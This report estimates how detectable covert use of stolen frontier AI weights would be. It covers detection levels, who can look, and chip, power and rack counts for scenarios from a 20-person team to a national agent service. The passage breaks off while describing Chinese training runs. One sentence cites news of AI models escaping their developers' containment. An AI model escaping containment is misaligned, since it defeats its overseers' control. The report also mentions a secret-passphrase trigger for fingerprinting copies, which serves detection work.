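# How detectable covert use of a stolen frontier AI model would be

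## What a thief still needs after taking the weights, and what counts as detection

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable systems of its day. A finished model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone with a copy can run it. A foreign state or criminal group that stole the weights could use the model in private, without the developer's safeguards and perhaps without the developer ever knowing. Whether anyone would notice depends on how much equipment such use takes and who is in a position to look.

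Developers produce the weights through training, which runs on thousands of specialised chips for months and adjusts the weights until the model's answers are good. Running the finished model is called inference, or serving, and for a single user it takes far less computation than training. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Each conversation or agent that it serves at a given moment is one stream.

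### What theft saves, and what it does not

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the policy research institute RAND (2024), describes the weights as the product of everything that is hard about building a model: the computing power for training, the training data and the improvements in method. A thief who has the weights needs none of these and, according to RAND, lacks only computing power for inference and the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together). The architecture is not much of an obstacle, since many employees have to know it and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

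A thief needs enough chips to hold the weights in the chips' own memory while the model runs. RAND estimates that the files of frontier models are terabytes in size, more than any single chip holds, so even one stream takes several chips linked together. Beyond that minimum, the number of chips grows with the number of streams served at once and with the context length, which is the number of tokens the model must keep available while it answers. The chips also need electricity, cooling, and serving software that splits the model across them and queues the requests. Free serving software exists for openly published models, but a thief would have to adapt it to the stolen model.

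A thief still needs engineers to run the model, though not many. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews would probably not be a robust check on small deployments of frontier models, because these need so few people.

Someone who steals only a model's weights does not gain the ability to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the weights, a discrete digital object, with the know-how behind them, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The weights reveal some of that know-how but not most of it. A stolen copy therefore starts to fall behind once the developer builds a better model, so the thief has reason to use it soon.

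The thief also has reason to use the model quietly. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal post by Banerjee, argues that a state short of chips could not undercut the original developer by selling access, and that the developer could easily recognise a copy offered to the public. Private use looks more attractive. The thief could strip out the safeguards to get help with surveillance or weapons, or speed up its own AI research with a model that nobody outside the developer has yet seen. Banerjee also lists other motives, including selling the file to another government and publishing it for ideological reasons. Publication would be easy to notice. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press covered both leaks, of a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024, but neither is much of a guide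 to a theft by someone who wants to avoid attention.

Weight theft differs from distillation, in which one company trains its own model on the answers of another's. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024. Distillation passes through the developer's own service, so the developer has records of it. The copier must still train a model, and the result is an imitation with its own weights. Someone who has stolen the weights can run the original model without further contact with the developer.

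The theft also removes what may be the best chance of monitoring a model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that monitoring inference only works if it covers every running copy. They propose keeping the weights inside a few closely guarded data centres, and suggest this may be the only chance to monitor inference. Once a copy is stolen, someone has to find it before its use can be monitored.

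### Measuring a deployment

AI chips vary in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *AI Chip Users* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a thousand of them count as about 2,300 H100-equivalents. The unit suits training better than inference. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, as far as the group knows, while inference more likely uses a shorter format. A count of operations also leaves out memory, which a thief needs just as much.

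Operators mount the chips in racks. Unless another product is named, "rack" here means the cabinet described on NVIDIA's *GB200 NVL72* page, which holds 72 liquid-cooled Blackwell chips linked so closely that they behave like one very large chip.

Power figures can refer to IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, or facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI puts facility power 20 to 50% higher than IT power across the 96 sites in its directory. Both figures usually describe capacity. Average consumption is about 60 to 80% of capacity because chips are sometimes idle or down for maintenance.

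Covert use could be anything from a handful of chips to a large data centre, and the prospects of finding it differ so much over that range that a single answer would be useless. Three sizes, by facility power, keep the cases apart:

| Deployment | Facility power | Rough capacity, at 1 kW per H100-equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | under 1 MW | under 1,000 H100-equivalents |
| Medium | 1 to 10 MW | 1,000 to 10,000 |
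| Large | over 10 MW | over 10,000 |

The conversion of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent comes from Koopmanschap and Barten (2026). Their paper, *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how detection weakens as a facility shrinks and found a sharp drop below about 10 MW. The conversion is a round number, and the actual figure varies with the hardware. Scher and Thiergart put 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives estimates for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that work out to 2.1 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, because the Chinese chips do less work per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives projections for Google's Omaha site in 2028 that work out to less than half a kilowatt. A thief with newer chips gets more use of the model out of the same electricity, so a deployment with a small power draw becomes more capable every year.

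### Four things that "detection" can mean

Someone who reports having detected covert use of a stolen model might have established any of the following:

1. A site exists: some building is, or contains, a data centre.
2. The site holds AI chips, as opposed to the ordinary servers that fill most data centres.
3. A frontier model is running on those chips.
4. That model is the stolen one.

Most published work on detection is about finding sites and chips. It grew out of proposals for treaties to limit AI development, under which an undeclared cluster of chips would be a violation or at least a reason to inspect. But many people lawfully own AI chips and run capable models on them, so only evidence that a model is the stolen one separates the thief from everyone else.

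Suppose a cloud company runs a 30 MW data centre that is listed in public directories, and rents its legally bought chips to hundreds of customers. One customer loads a stolen model onto three or four racks for its own staff to use. An analyst can locate the building with satellite images and may learn which chips are inside from the company's announcements, but neither finding would be evidence of the theft. From outside, the building and chips would look the same, and the electricity bill nearly the same, if that customer were running a model it had downloaded with the publisher's permission. The cloud company itself might not know that the model was stolen.

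Baker and colleagues point out that finding a data centre is a long way from knowing what its owner or tenants do with it. The public record shows this gap even at sites where there is no suggestion of anything improper. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha data centre holds 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, and it lists the four types of chip it believes are there. It names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative". Its entry for the Huawei site names the owner of the chips but no user. If open sources cannot show which company uses a campus of that size, they will not show which model weights are loaded on some of its racks.

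The same authors divide undeclared computing into hidden clusters and undeclared work on known clusters. A thief can do either, and the two call for different searches. Finding the building is progress only if the site was hidden, because its owner will then have to explain it.

The findings can also come in a different order from the list. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to give a telltale response to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious public service. A match would identify the stolen model but not its location. An informant might likewise report that an organisation has the weights but not know where it runs them.

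### Who can look

Open-source researchers work from what anyone can buy or read, mainly commercial satellite images, building permits, company statements and the news. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* names Epoch AI, which publishes its results, and SemiAnalysis, which sells them. Their coverage has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that its directory covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity by 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. The directory favours big sites, and Epoch AI says it may miss many data centres under 100 MW. All three deployment sizes in the table are below 100 MW, except the very top of the largest.

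Export-control enforcers, in the United States chiefly a bureau of the Commerce Department, begin by tracing the chips. They can demand sales records from companies under their jurisdiction and carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer declared and are being used as declared. A check abroad generally needs the host government's consent. These powers can show who received a chip and sometimes where it went, but they reveal much less about what it is computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without some form of know-your-customer rule, which would require suppliers to verify who their customers are.

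Intelligence agencies can try to make all four findings. Baker and colleagues say that agencies can use human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations, and may be able to act without anyone's cooperation. They also say it is unclear how effective such work is. Outsiders can hardly be more certain, because agencies may have capabilities that the open literature does not reflect, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Any public estimate of what an agency would find is therefore partly a guess, and it could be too low.

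Whoever searches for a stolen model will probably need the developer's help with the final step, confirming that a suspect model is a copy. The most direct way to do this is to compare the suspect model's weights with the originals, which the developer holds.

### When nobody is looking

That help depends on the developer knowing about the theft. Copying the weights leaves the original in place and doesn't interrupt service to customers, so it is safer to start by assuming that the developer has noticed nothing. A developer that has noticed may still keep quiet. In July 2026, the California broadcaster KQED reported on AI models that had escaped their developers' containment and found that no rule required public disclosure of such incidents, although the state has one for ordinary data breaches. Those incidents were not thefts of weights, but they show how much outsiders can depend on a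 company's willingness to disclose what happened.

Without a report of theft, an analyst has no suspect and no particular reason to search. A general sweep would also face a low base rate, meaning that few of the sites searched would be running a stolen model. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW. If one site in 20,000 were running a stolen model, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sites would produce about 200 false alarms for one true case. No test anywhere near that accurate exists for telling from outside which model a data centre is running. If the developer discovers the theft and can say roughly when it happened and who was probably behind it, analysts can narrow the search to the sites the suspected organisation owns or rents.

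## Estimating the chips needed for each kind of use

The size of the site analysts should look for depends on what the thief wants from the model. A few people hunting for software flaws need few chips, whereas a public service for a whole country needs many. Analysts can roughly estimate the number of racks needed by dividing the tokens per second a use requires by the tokens per second one rack can produce. For an openly published model, outsiders can estimate a rack's output fairly well because the chips' specifications are public. They know much less about how heavily a thief's staff would use the model, and developers keep the size of their best models secret.

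### Memory sets the minimum

The memory a model's weights need is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) times the bytes each one takes up. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi has a trillion parameters at 4 bits (half a byte) each, so its weights take up 500 GB. A GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of fast memory, or about 186 GB per chip, so three chips could hold Kimi's weights with a little to spare.

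Each stream needs memory too. For every token in view, the model keeps intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recompute them with each new word. Engineers call this store the KV cache. On Epoch AI's figures, Kimi's cache takes about 280 MB for a stream with 8,000 tokens in view, or 35 KB per token. The total is therefore:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + streams × context length × cache per token

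At 128,000 tokens, the cache for one stream takes about 4.5 GB. A rack can hold the weights and about 2,900 such streams, but it could not serve that many at a useful speed. Memory therefore sets the minimum size of a deployment, while the size of nearly any larger one depends on the speed required.

The smallest possible deployment needs very few chips. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a test in which one server with eight Blackwell chips ran GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters, at 340 tokens per second for a single user. Even a model with ten trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter, would take up only 5 TB, which would fit in the memory of 27 chips, well under half a rack.

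### Prefill, decode and batching

A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill it processes the whole input at once and fills the cache. During decode it writes the answer, one token at a time.

In both stages, chips have to fetch the same weights from memory before they can calculate with them. In prefill, one fetch serves thousands of input tokens, so the chips spend most of their time calculating, and calculation speed limits how fast they can work. In decode, each fetch yields only one new token per stream, so the chips spend most of their time waiting for data, and the limit is memory bandwidth (the rate at which chips can move data out of memory).

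Epoch AI calculates this for a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. A GB200 rack can move 576 TB per second, so fetching Kimi's 500 GB takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The rack repeats this for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes 868 milliseconds in total, however many streams share the fetches. Each stream adds about half a millisecond for fetching its own cache and about 1.5 milliseconds of calculation over the two stages.

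Serving many streams together so that they share each fetch is called batching. A rack can also calculate for one batch while it moves data for another, so the slower of the two activities sets the total time:

time for B streams = the longer of 1.5 × B milliseconds (calculation) and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds (moving data)

| Streams served together | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each stream |
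| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 667,000 | 330 |

No real rack reaches these ideal speeds, but real racks follow the same pattern. Running a hundred streams takes hardly more time than running one. Beyond about 870 streams, calculation becomes the limit, and adding more slows them all without increasing total output.

A small deployment generates fewer tokens per chip because it has fewer streams to batch. The mixture-of-experts design of current models such as Kimi makes this worse. Kimi uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token, but different requests use different parts of the model. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that even a modest batch can therefore force the chips to fetch nearly all the weights. A deployment needs many users for each fetched weight to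 serve many requests.

Serving each user faster also reduces each chip's total output. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output of each chip from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. A team with 1% of a big public service's users will therefore need more than 1% of its chips, so an analyst can't estimate the team's fleet by scaling down the service's in proportion.

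### What a real rack produces

Epoch AI's full calculation includes one more common technique, speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one pass. With this and some finer details included, the theoretical output of a GB200 rack is a little over 600,000 tokens per second.

To find out how far real systems fall short, the group compared its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 in InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public collection of speed measurements. K2.5 appears to have the same core design as K2.6. The uncorrected theory overestimated performance by a factor of five on average, though the error shrank at high throughput. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their advertised calculation speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This correction lowered the estimate to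 about 400,000 output tokens per second. That figure is still an extrapolation, because the largest InferenceX runs for Kimi used far fewer chips than a full rack has.

Epoch AI then scaled up to all the Blackwell racks Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which it estimated at 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks. Dividing its world totals by those 48,000 racks gives an average per rack for each context length. The last column is that average divided by 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed Epoch AI considers acceptable to a user.

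| Input tokens per request | World output, tokens per second | Output per rack, tokens per second | Most streams per rack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 417,000 | 11,900 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | 3,600 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10,400 | 300 |

Context length matters more than anything else in the table. When the input grows about fivefold between the last two rows, the output falls twelvefold, because the model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the work grows with the square of the length.

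The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for AI agents, however. It treats every request as a fresh document that the model has to read from the beginning. An agent working through a long task mostly rereads what it has already seen, and the cache from earlier steps spares it the prefill. SemiAnalysis has built a test from real coding sessions in which the median input is 140,000 tokens and, in theory, 99.2% of a typical input could come from the cache. If caching worked that well, fetching the cache would replace prefill as the bottleneck. At 4.5 GB per output token and 30% of the rack's bandwidth, the limit works out to about 39,000 tokens per second, nearly four times the figure in the table. (Speculative decoding would raise it and fixed delays would lower it.)

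### Larger models

A stolen frontier model would probably need more chips to run than Kimi, but nobody outside the developers knows how many more. The memory needed depends on the total number of parameters. Most of the computation, at least at short contexts, depends on the number of active parameters, which are those the model uses for a given token.

One clue is that OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as Moonshot charges for Kimi. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps half of its price as margin while Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, serving GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much as serving Kimi.

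Researchers have also tried to infer a model's size from its answers. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, measured how accurately models continue famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, since larger models memorise more of them. The method gives only a lower bound on size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) similarly tests models on obscure facts, and notes that estimates from price and speed are uncertain by a factor of two or more. Its own size estimates for closed models change several-fold depending on how one scores wrong answers.

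The highest figures come from an online forum, where a contributor guesses in *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 has ten trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active. Kimi has about one-fortieth as many active parameters. The guess fits Anthropic's prices if the company's margins are above 80%, but many other guesses would fit too.

It is reasonable to assume that a current frontier model takes five times as much computation to run as Kimi, with 40 times as an upper limit. The multiplier is less reliable at long contexts, where most of the computation goes into comparing tokens with one another and the amount required depends on the model's design. Epoch AI measured how long models take to begin answering as inputs get longer. The delay grew at an increasing rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models but almost linearly for Anthropic's Claude 5 models.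 If computation also grew linearly, going from 25,000 to 128,000 input tokens would cut a rack's output to about a fifth instead of a twelfth.

### Older and Chinese chips

One GB200 rack equals about 180 H100s in peak 8-bit operations, but replacing it would take far more than 180. The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a trial on 96 H100s with a DeepSeek model not much smaller than Kimi. Prefill and decode ran on separate servers of eight chips each. With inputs of 2,000 tokens, each prefill server processed 52,300 input tokens per second and each decode server produced 22,300 output tokens per second. At those rates, producing 400,000 output tokens per second, with eight input tokens for each output token, would take about 79 servers, or 630 H100s. Blackwell chips have native 4-bit arithmetic and faster links, and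 serving software has improved since that trial.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the strongest Chinese chip of 2026, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, according to Epoch AI. It has 144 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4 TB per second. On paper, matching a GB200 rack takes 144 of these chips for memory bandwidth and 360 for 4-bit calculation speed. The higher count applies to processing long inputs that aren't cached, and the lower one to agents with good caching, which need mainly bandwidth. Epoch AI expects Huawei's less mature software to widen the gap in practice. Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them, and its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascends across 16 racks.

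Serving software can affect the number of chips needed as much as the type of chip does. SemiAnalysis found that the speed of DeepSeek's V4 model on AMD chips rose more than a hundredfold in the first 26 days after its release, as engineers fixed the serving code. A thief who has the weights but not the developer's serving software could get very little output from a large number of chips for the first few weeks.

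### A check against DeepSeek's own fleet

AI companies rarely say how many chips they use to serve their models. DeepSeek disclosed how many it used from noon on 27 February to noon on 28 February 2025, when it was running a popular public service on two models, V3 and R1. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's account.

The models received 608 billion input tokens that day, 56% of them from cache, and generated 168 billion. They ran on an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278, each with eight H800s, or 1,814 chips on average and 2,224 at the peak. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same calculation speed and slower links between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that V3 was trained on 2,048 H800s, so the serving fleet was about as large as the training cluster. Each user received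 20 to 22 tokens per second, which implies roughly 90,000 streams at any moment.

The figures are consistent with one another. DeepSeek reports that each prefill server processes 73,700 input tokens per second and each decode server produces 14,800 output tokens per second. At those rates, the day's traffic would take 95 servers for prefill and 131 for decode, and the total of 226 is almost exactly the reported average.

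Epoch AI's method would have underestimated this fleet. Its 400,000 tokens per second for a GB200 rack come to about 2,200 for each H100-equivalent. DeepSeek's chips processed about 1,070, so an analyst who applied Epoch AI's rate to the traffic would have predicted fewer than 900 chips, half the real number. The true shortfall is larger because DeepSeek's requests were lighter, with fewer than four input tokens for each output token, compared with eight in Epoch AI's example. Some of the gap comes from older hardware and 8-bit arithmetic. Real services, unlike benchmarks, also keep spare capacity for busy moments. Analysts should treat chip counts from the rack figures as low estimates, too low by a factor of two or more if the thief has older chips.

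### A thousand researchers working with AI

Suppose a state wants to speed up its own AI research and gives a stolen model to 1,000 researchers. The best guide to how much they would use is OpenAI, which reports on its own staff. The company valued the median researcher's use of AI agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Turning that into racks takes several assumptions:

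1. Each of the 1,000 researchers uses as much as OpenAI's median researcher.
2. Every $300 buys 5 million output tokens. This is Epoch AI's conversion from the prices of Claude Opus 4.7, with 25 input tokens for each output token and 80% of the input at the cheaper cached rate. It gives 40 million output tokens per researcher per day.
3. The work is spread evenly over 24 hours, so the team as a whole needs about 463,000 output tokens per second.
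4. The stolen model costs as much to run as Kimi, and the racks perform at Epoch AI's corrected average with no spare capacity.

On these assumptions, the team needs about 4 racks (roughly 700 H100-equivalents) if requests average 25,000 input tokens, and about 44 racks (roughly 8,000 H100-equivalents) if they average 128,000. The team would generate a quarter as many output tokens per day as DeepSeek's whole public service did on the day for which it reported figures. At 25 input tokens per output token, the team would process more input than DeepSeek did, about a trillion tokens compared with 608 billion.

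Some of the assumptions make the result too low. A few heavy users account for much of the demand, which the median doesn't reflect. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's top researchers use up to $23,000 of AI a day. If a tenth of the team did that and the rest matched the median, total use would nearly double. Doing all the work in an eight-hour day would triple the number of racks needed, although agents can work at night. Usage is also climbing fast, as Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The median was just over $600 a day in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

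Other assumptions make the estimate too high, especially at long context. Longer inputs cost more, so $2,400 buys perhaps only a fifth as many output tokens at 128,000 input tokens as at 25,000. Near-perfect caching would reduce the 44 racks to about 12 even with the same number of output tokens.

OpenAI's figures for running time also suggest lower demand. Its agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, so 1,000 researchers would have about 1,900 agents running at any moment. At 35 tokens per second each, those agents would write about 67,000 tokens per second, a seventh of the figure derived from spending. Either OpenAI's agents write much faster than that or its $2,400 buys fewer tokens than Epoch AI's conversion implies, and both explanations are plausible.

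The model's size could matter more than all of this. If the model takes five times as much compute to run as Kimi, the team needs 19 racks at medium context and 220 at long context, or about 60 at long context with good caching. If it takes 40 times as much, the team needs about 150 racks at medium context. A few dozen racks is a reasonable best guess for a team of this size using a current frontier model, but the true number could be several times higher or lower.

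### A small team and a national service

A team of 20 working on cyberattacks or weapons research needs far fewer chips. At OpenAI's median rate, the team would use about 9,300 output tokens per second, which is 7% of a Kimi rack's capacity at medium context and 90% at long context. If each member ran four agents at once, the rack would serve 80 streams, well below the 300 it can manage at long context. A model of Kimi's size could run on a single eight-chip server if the team accepted slower answers. A model five times as large would need at least 14 chips just to hold its weights. Even if all 20 members used tokens at the $23,000 rate, they would fill less than one Kimi rack at medium context and eight or nine at long context.

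The number of chips a national public service needs depends mostly on whether people chat with the model or set agents to work. A chat service with 50 million daily users who each send ten requests of 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens would generate 500 billion output tokens a day, three times DeepSeek's output in early 2025. A model of Kimi's size could deliver that from 14 racks, or 28 if peak demand is double the average. This estimate fits Epoch AI's figures for Google, which was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its products in spring 2026. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, as Epoch AI assumes, about 310 racks running Kimi could have handled all of Google's traffic.

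Widespread use of agents would require far more chips. Meta's employees averaged about 1 million output tokens a day each, by Epoch AI's estimate. If 10 million office workers used a stolen model at that rate, they would need about 930 racks for a Kimi-sized model, or 4,600 for one that needs five times as much compute per token. Those 4,600 racks amount to more than 800,000 H100-equivalents, close to the total that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

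| Use | Output tokens per second | Racks, model of Kimi's size | Racks, model five times as costly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team of 20, long context | 9,300 | 1 | 4 to 5 |
| 1,000 researchers, medium context | 463,000 | 4 | 19 |
| 1,000 researchers, long context | 463,000 | 44 | 220 |
| Chat for 50 million people, at peak | 11.6 million | 28 | 140 |
| Agents for 10 million workers, medium context | 116 million | 930 | 4,600 |

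### Are stolen weights worth much without a large fleet?

A shortage of chips might protect the developer even after a theft, because the thief needs chips to run the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that recent training methods improve models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. If he is right, much of the improvement requires extra computation at every use, and a thief with only enough chips for short answers would get much less than the model's full ability.

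Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. A thief benefits less from this than an ordinary customer does. Part of the fall comes from better chips and serving software, which a thief can use. Part comes from newer, smaller models that match older, larger ones, which doesn't make the stolen model cheaper to run. Once an open model of the same ability is cheaper to run, the thief has no reason to keep using the stolen one.

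The argument is right about mass use. Giving agents to millions of workers takes hundreds or thousands of racks, and a state with that many chips could legally run an open model on them. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Stealing a closed model would therefore give the state a service about four months more advanced, but wouldn't reduce the number of chips it needs.

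It fails for the small team, because a single rack running a Kimi-sized model at long context generates about 900 million tokens a day. Shared among 20 people, that is 45 million each, slightly more than the median OpenAI researcher's 40 million. If a problem needs very long outputs, the team can give it the whole rack. The team gains a head start, which is longer than average in cyber operations: Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open model six to seven months behind the closed frontier in October 2026. Half a year with a model that finds flaws other models miss could be worth a great deal to an intelligence service, and the service would need so few chips that counting them would hardly help a detector.

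The thousand researchers are an intermediate case. A state with an AI industry could easily supply a few dozen racks, so a lack of chips for inference would not stop the project. But AI research also needs chips for experiments, and OpenAI lists computing power among the limits on its own progress. A state short of chips would have to divide them between running the stolen model and testing the ideas it produced. The theft would still speed up the state's research, though by less than the same model speeds up the developer's.

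## Comparing serving with training in chips, power, floor space and time

A thief who steals a model's weights doesn't have to train the model, so anyone trying to detect its use has to look for the hardware that runs it instead of a training cluster. The number of chips needed depends on how the model is used. Serving a team of 20 takes about a hundredth of the chips of a frontier training run, or fewer. Serving a thousand researchers may take as many chips as some Chinese companies recently used to train a model, and serving the general public can take more than any known training run.

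### Operations per token

For each token it processes, a model multiplies every active parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per active parameter. Training begins with the same calculation, then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. The usual rules of thumb are therefore:

serving = 2 × active parameters × tokens

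training = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Serving has used as many operations as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens in service as it did in training. This count includes both input and output tokens, but excludes tokens read from the cache.

Both rules omit the work of comparing tokens with one another, so they underestimate the computation needed for long contexts. They also understate how many chips serving needs, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in the main part of training, and a lower rate in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of that stage is inference, so a training run includes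 a good deal of the same kind of work that a thief's chips would do.

### The footprint of one rack

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the power of a GB200 rack at 1,833 W per chip, or 132 kW for all 72 chips. It adds about 14% for other computing equipment on the site, with a plausible range of 0% to 35%. Adding 14% brings IT power to 150 kW per rack.

Cooling and other overheads add to the power a rack draws. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power at sites run by giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere. A rack therefore needs 180 to 210 kW of facility power. It holds 182 H100-equivalents, so this is close to the round figure of one kilowatt each. A small deployment, under 1 MW, can power about five racks, and a medium one about 50.

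The floor areas in this section assume 3 square metres per rack. The cabinet takes up about 0.7, and the rest is a share of the aisles. Transformers and chillers need more room, often outdoors. An AI rack would fit in a small office, but it differs from ordinary equipment in how much power and cooling it needs in one spot.

Weaker chips take up much more room for the same capacity. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2026 is 1.5 million chips with the combined capacity of 880,000 H100s, or about 0.6 H100s per chip. At that rate, the 384 chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which fills 16 racks, match about 225 H100s. Matching the capacity of Nvidia's racks with this system would take about 13 times as many racks.

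### A frontier training run

The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its research is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10²⁶ operations. To compare it with serving, one can work out how many GB200 racks would do the job in 100 days, whatever chips xAI really used:

1. A GB200 chip performs 2.53 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, or about 5×10¹⁵.
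2. At 35% of peak speed, a rack of 72 performs about 1.26×10¹⁷ per second.
3. Over 100 days, one rack performs about 1.09×10²⁴.
4. Dividing 5×10²⁶ by that number gives about 460 racks.

Those racks would hold 33,000 chips and draw 61 MW on their own, 69 MW with the other computing equipment, and 83 to 97 MW with cooling. They would cover about 1,400 square metres. A single rack would need 126 years to do the same work.

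At least one later training run was larger. The New York Times estimated in October 2026 that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ operations, as cited in Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That is twice Grok 4's total and would take about 920 racks running for 100 days.

But not all frontier models need runs of this size. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took considerably less. They include some models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and said outsiders had overestimated the size of Anthropic's runs. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need only 92 racks for 100 days.

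The disclosure may not apply to the company's largest models. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so OpenAI's runs have probably not grown steadily.

Even the largest of these runs would occupy only part of the largest data centres. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. An Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves Anthropic had 1,037 MW, and the Stargate site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Running at 35% of peak speed, all of Colossus 2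 could repeat Grok 4's training in under six days.

The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft's planned Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of a year ago could complete more than 20 such runs every month. A thief's single rack has about one eight-thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

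### Training without a giant cluster

The comparison with Grok 4 exaggerates the gap, because a company can train a strong model on far fewer chips. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* estimated the size of five recent training runs by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. It identified the type of chip from numerical traces in the published weights. It estimated the number of chips using the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, and assumed the chips ran at 35% of peak speed.

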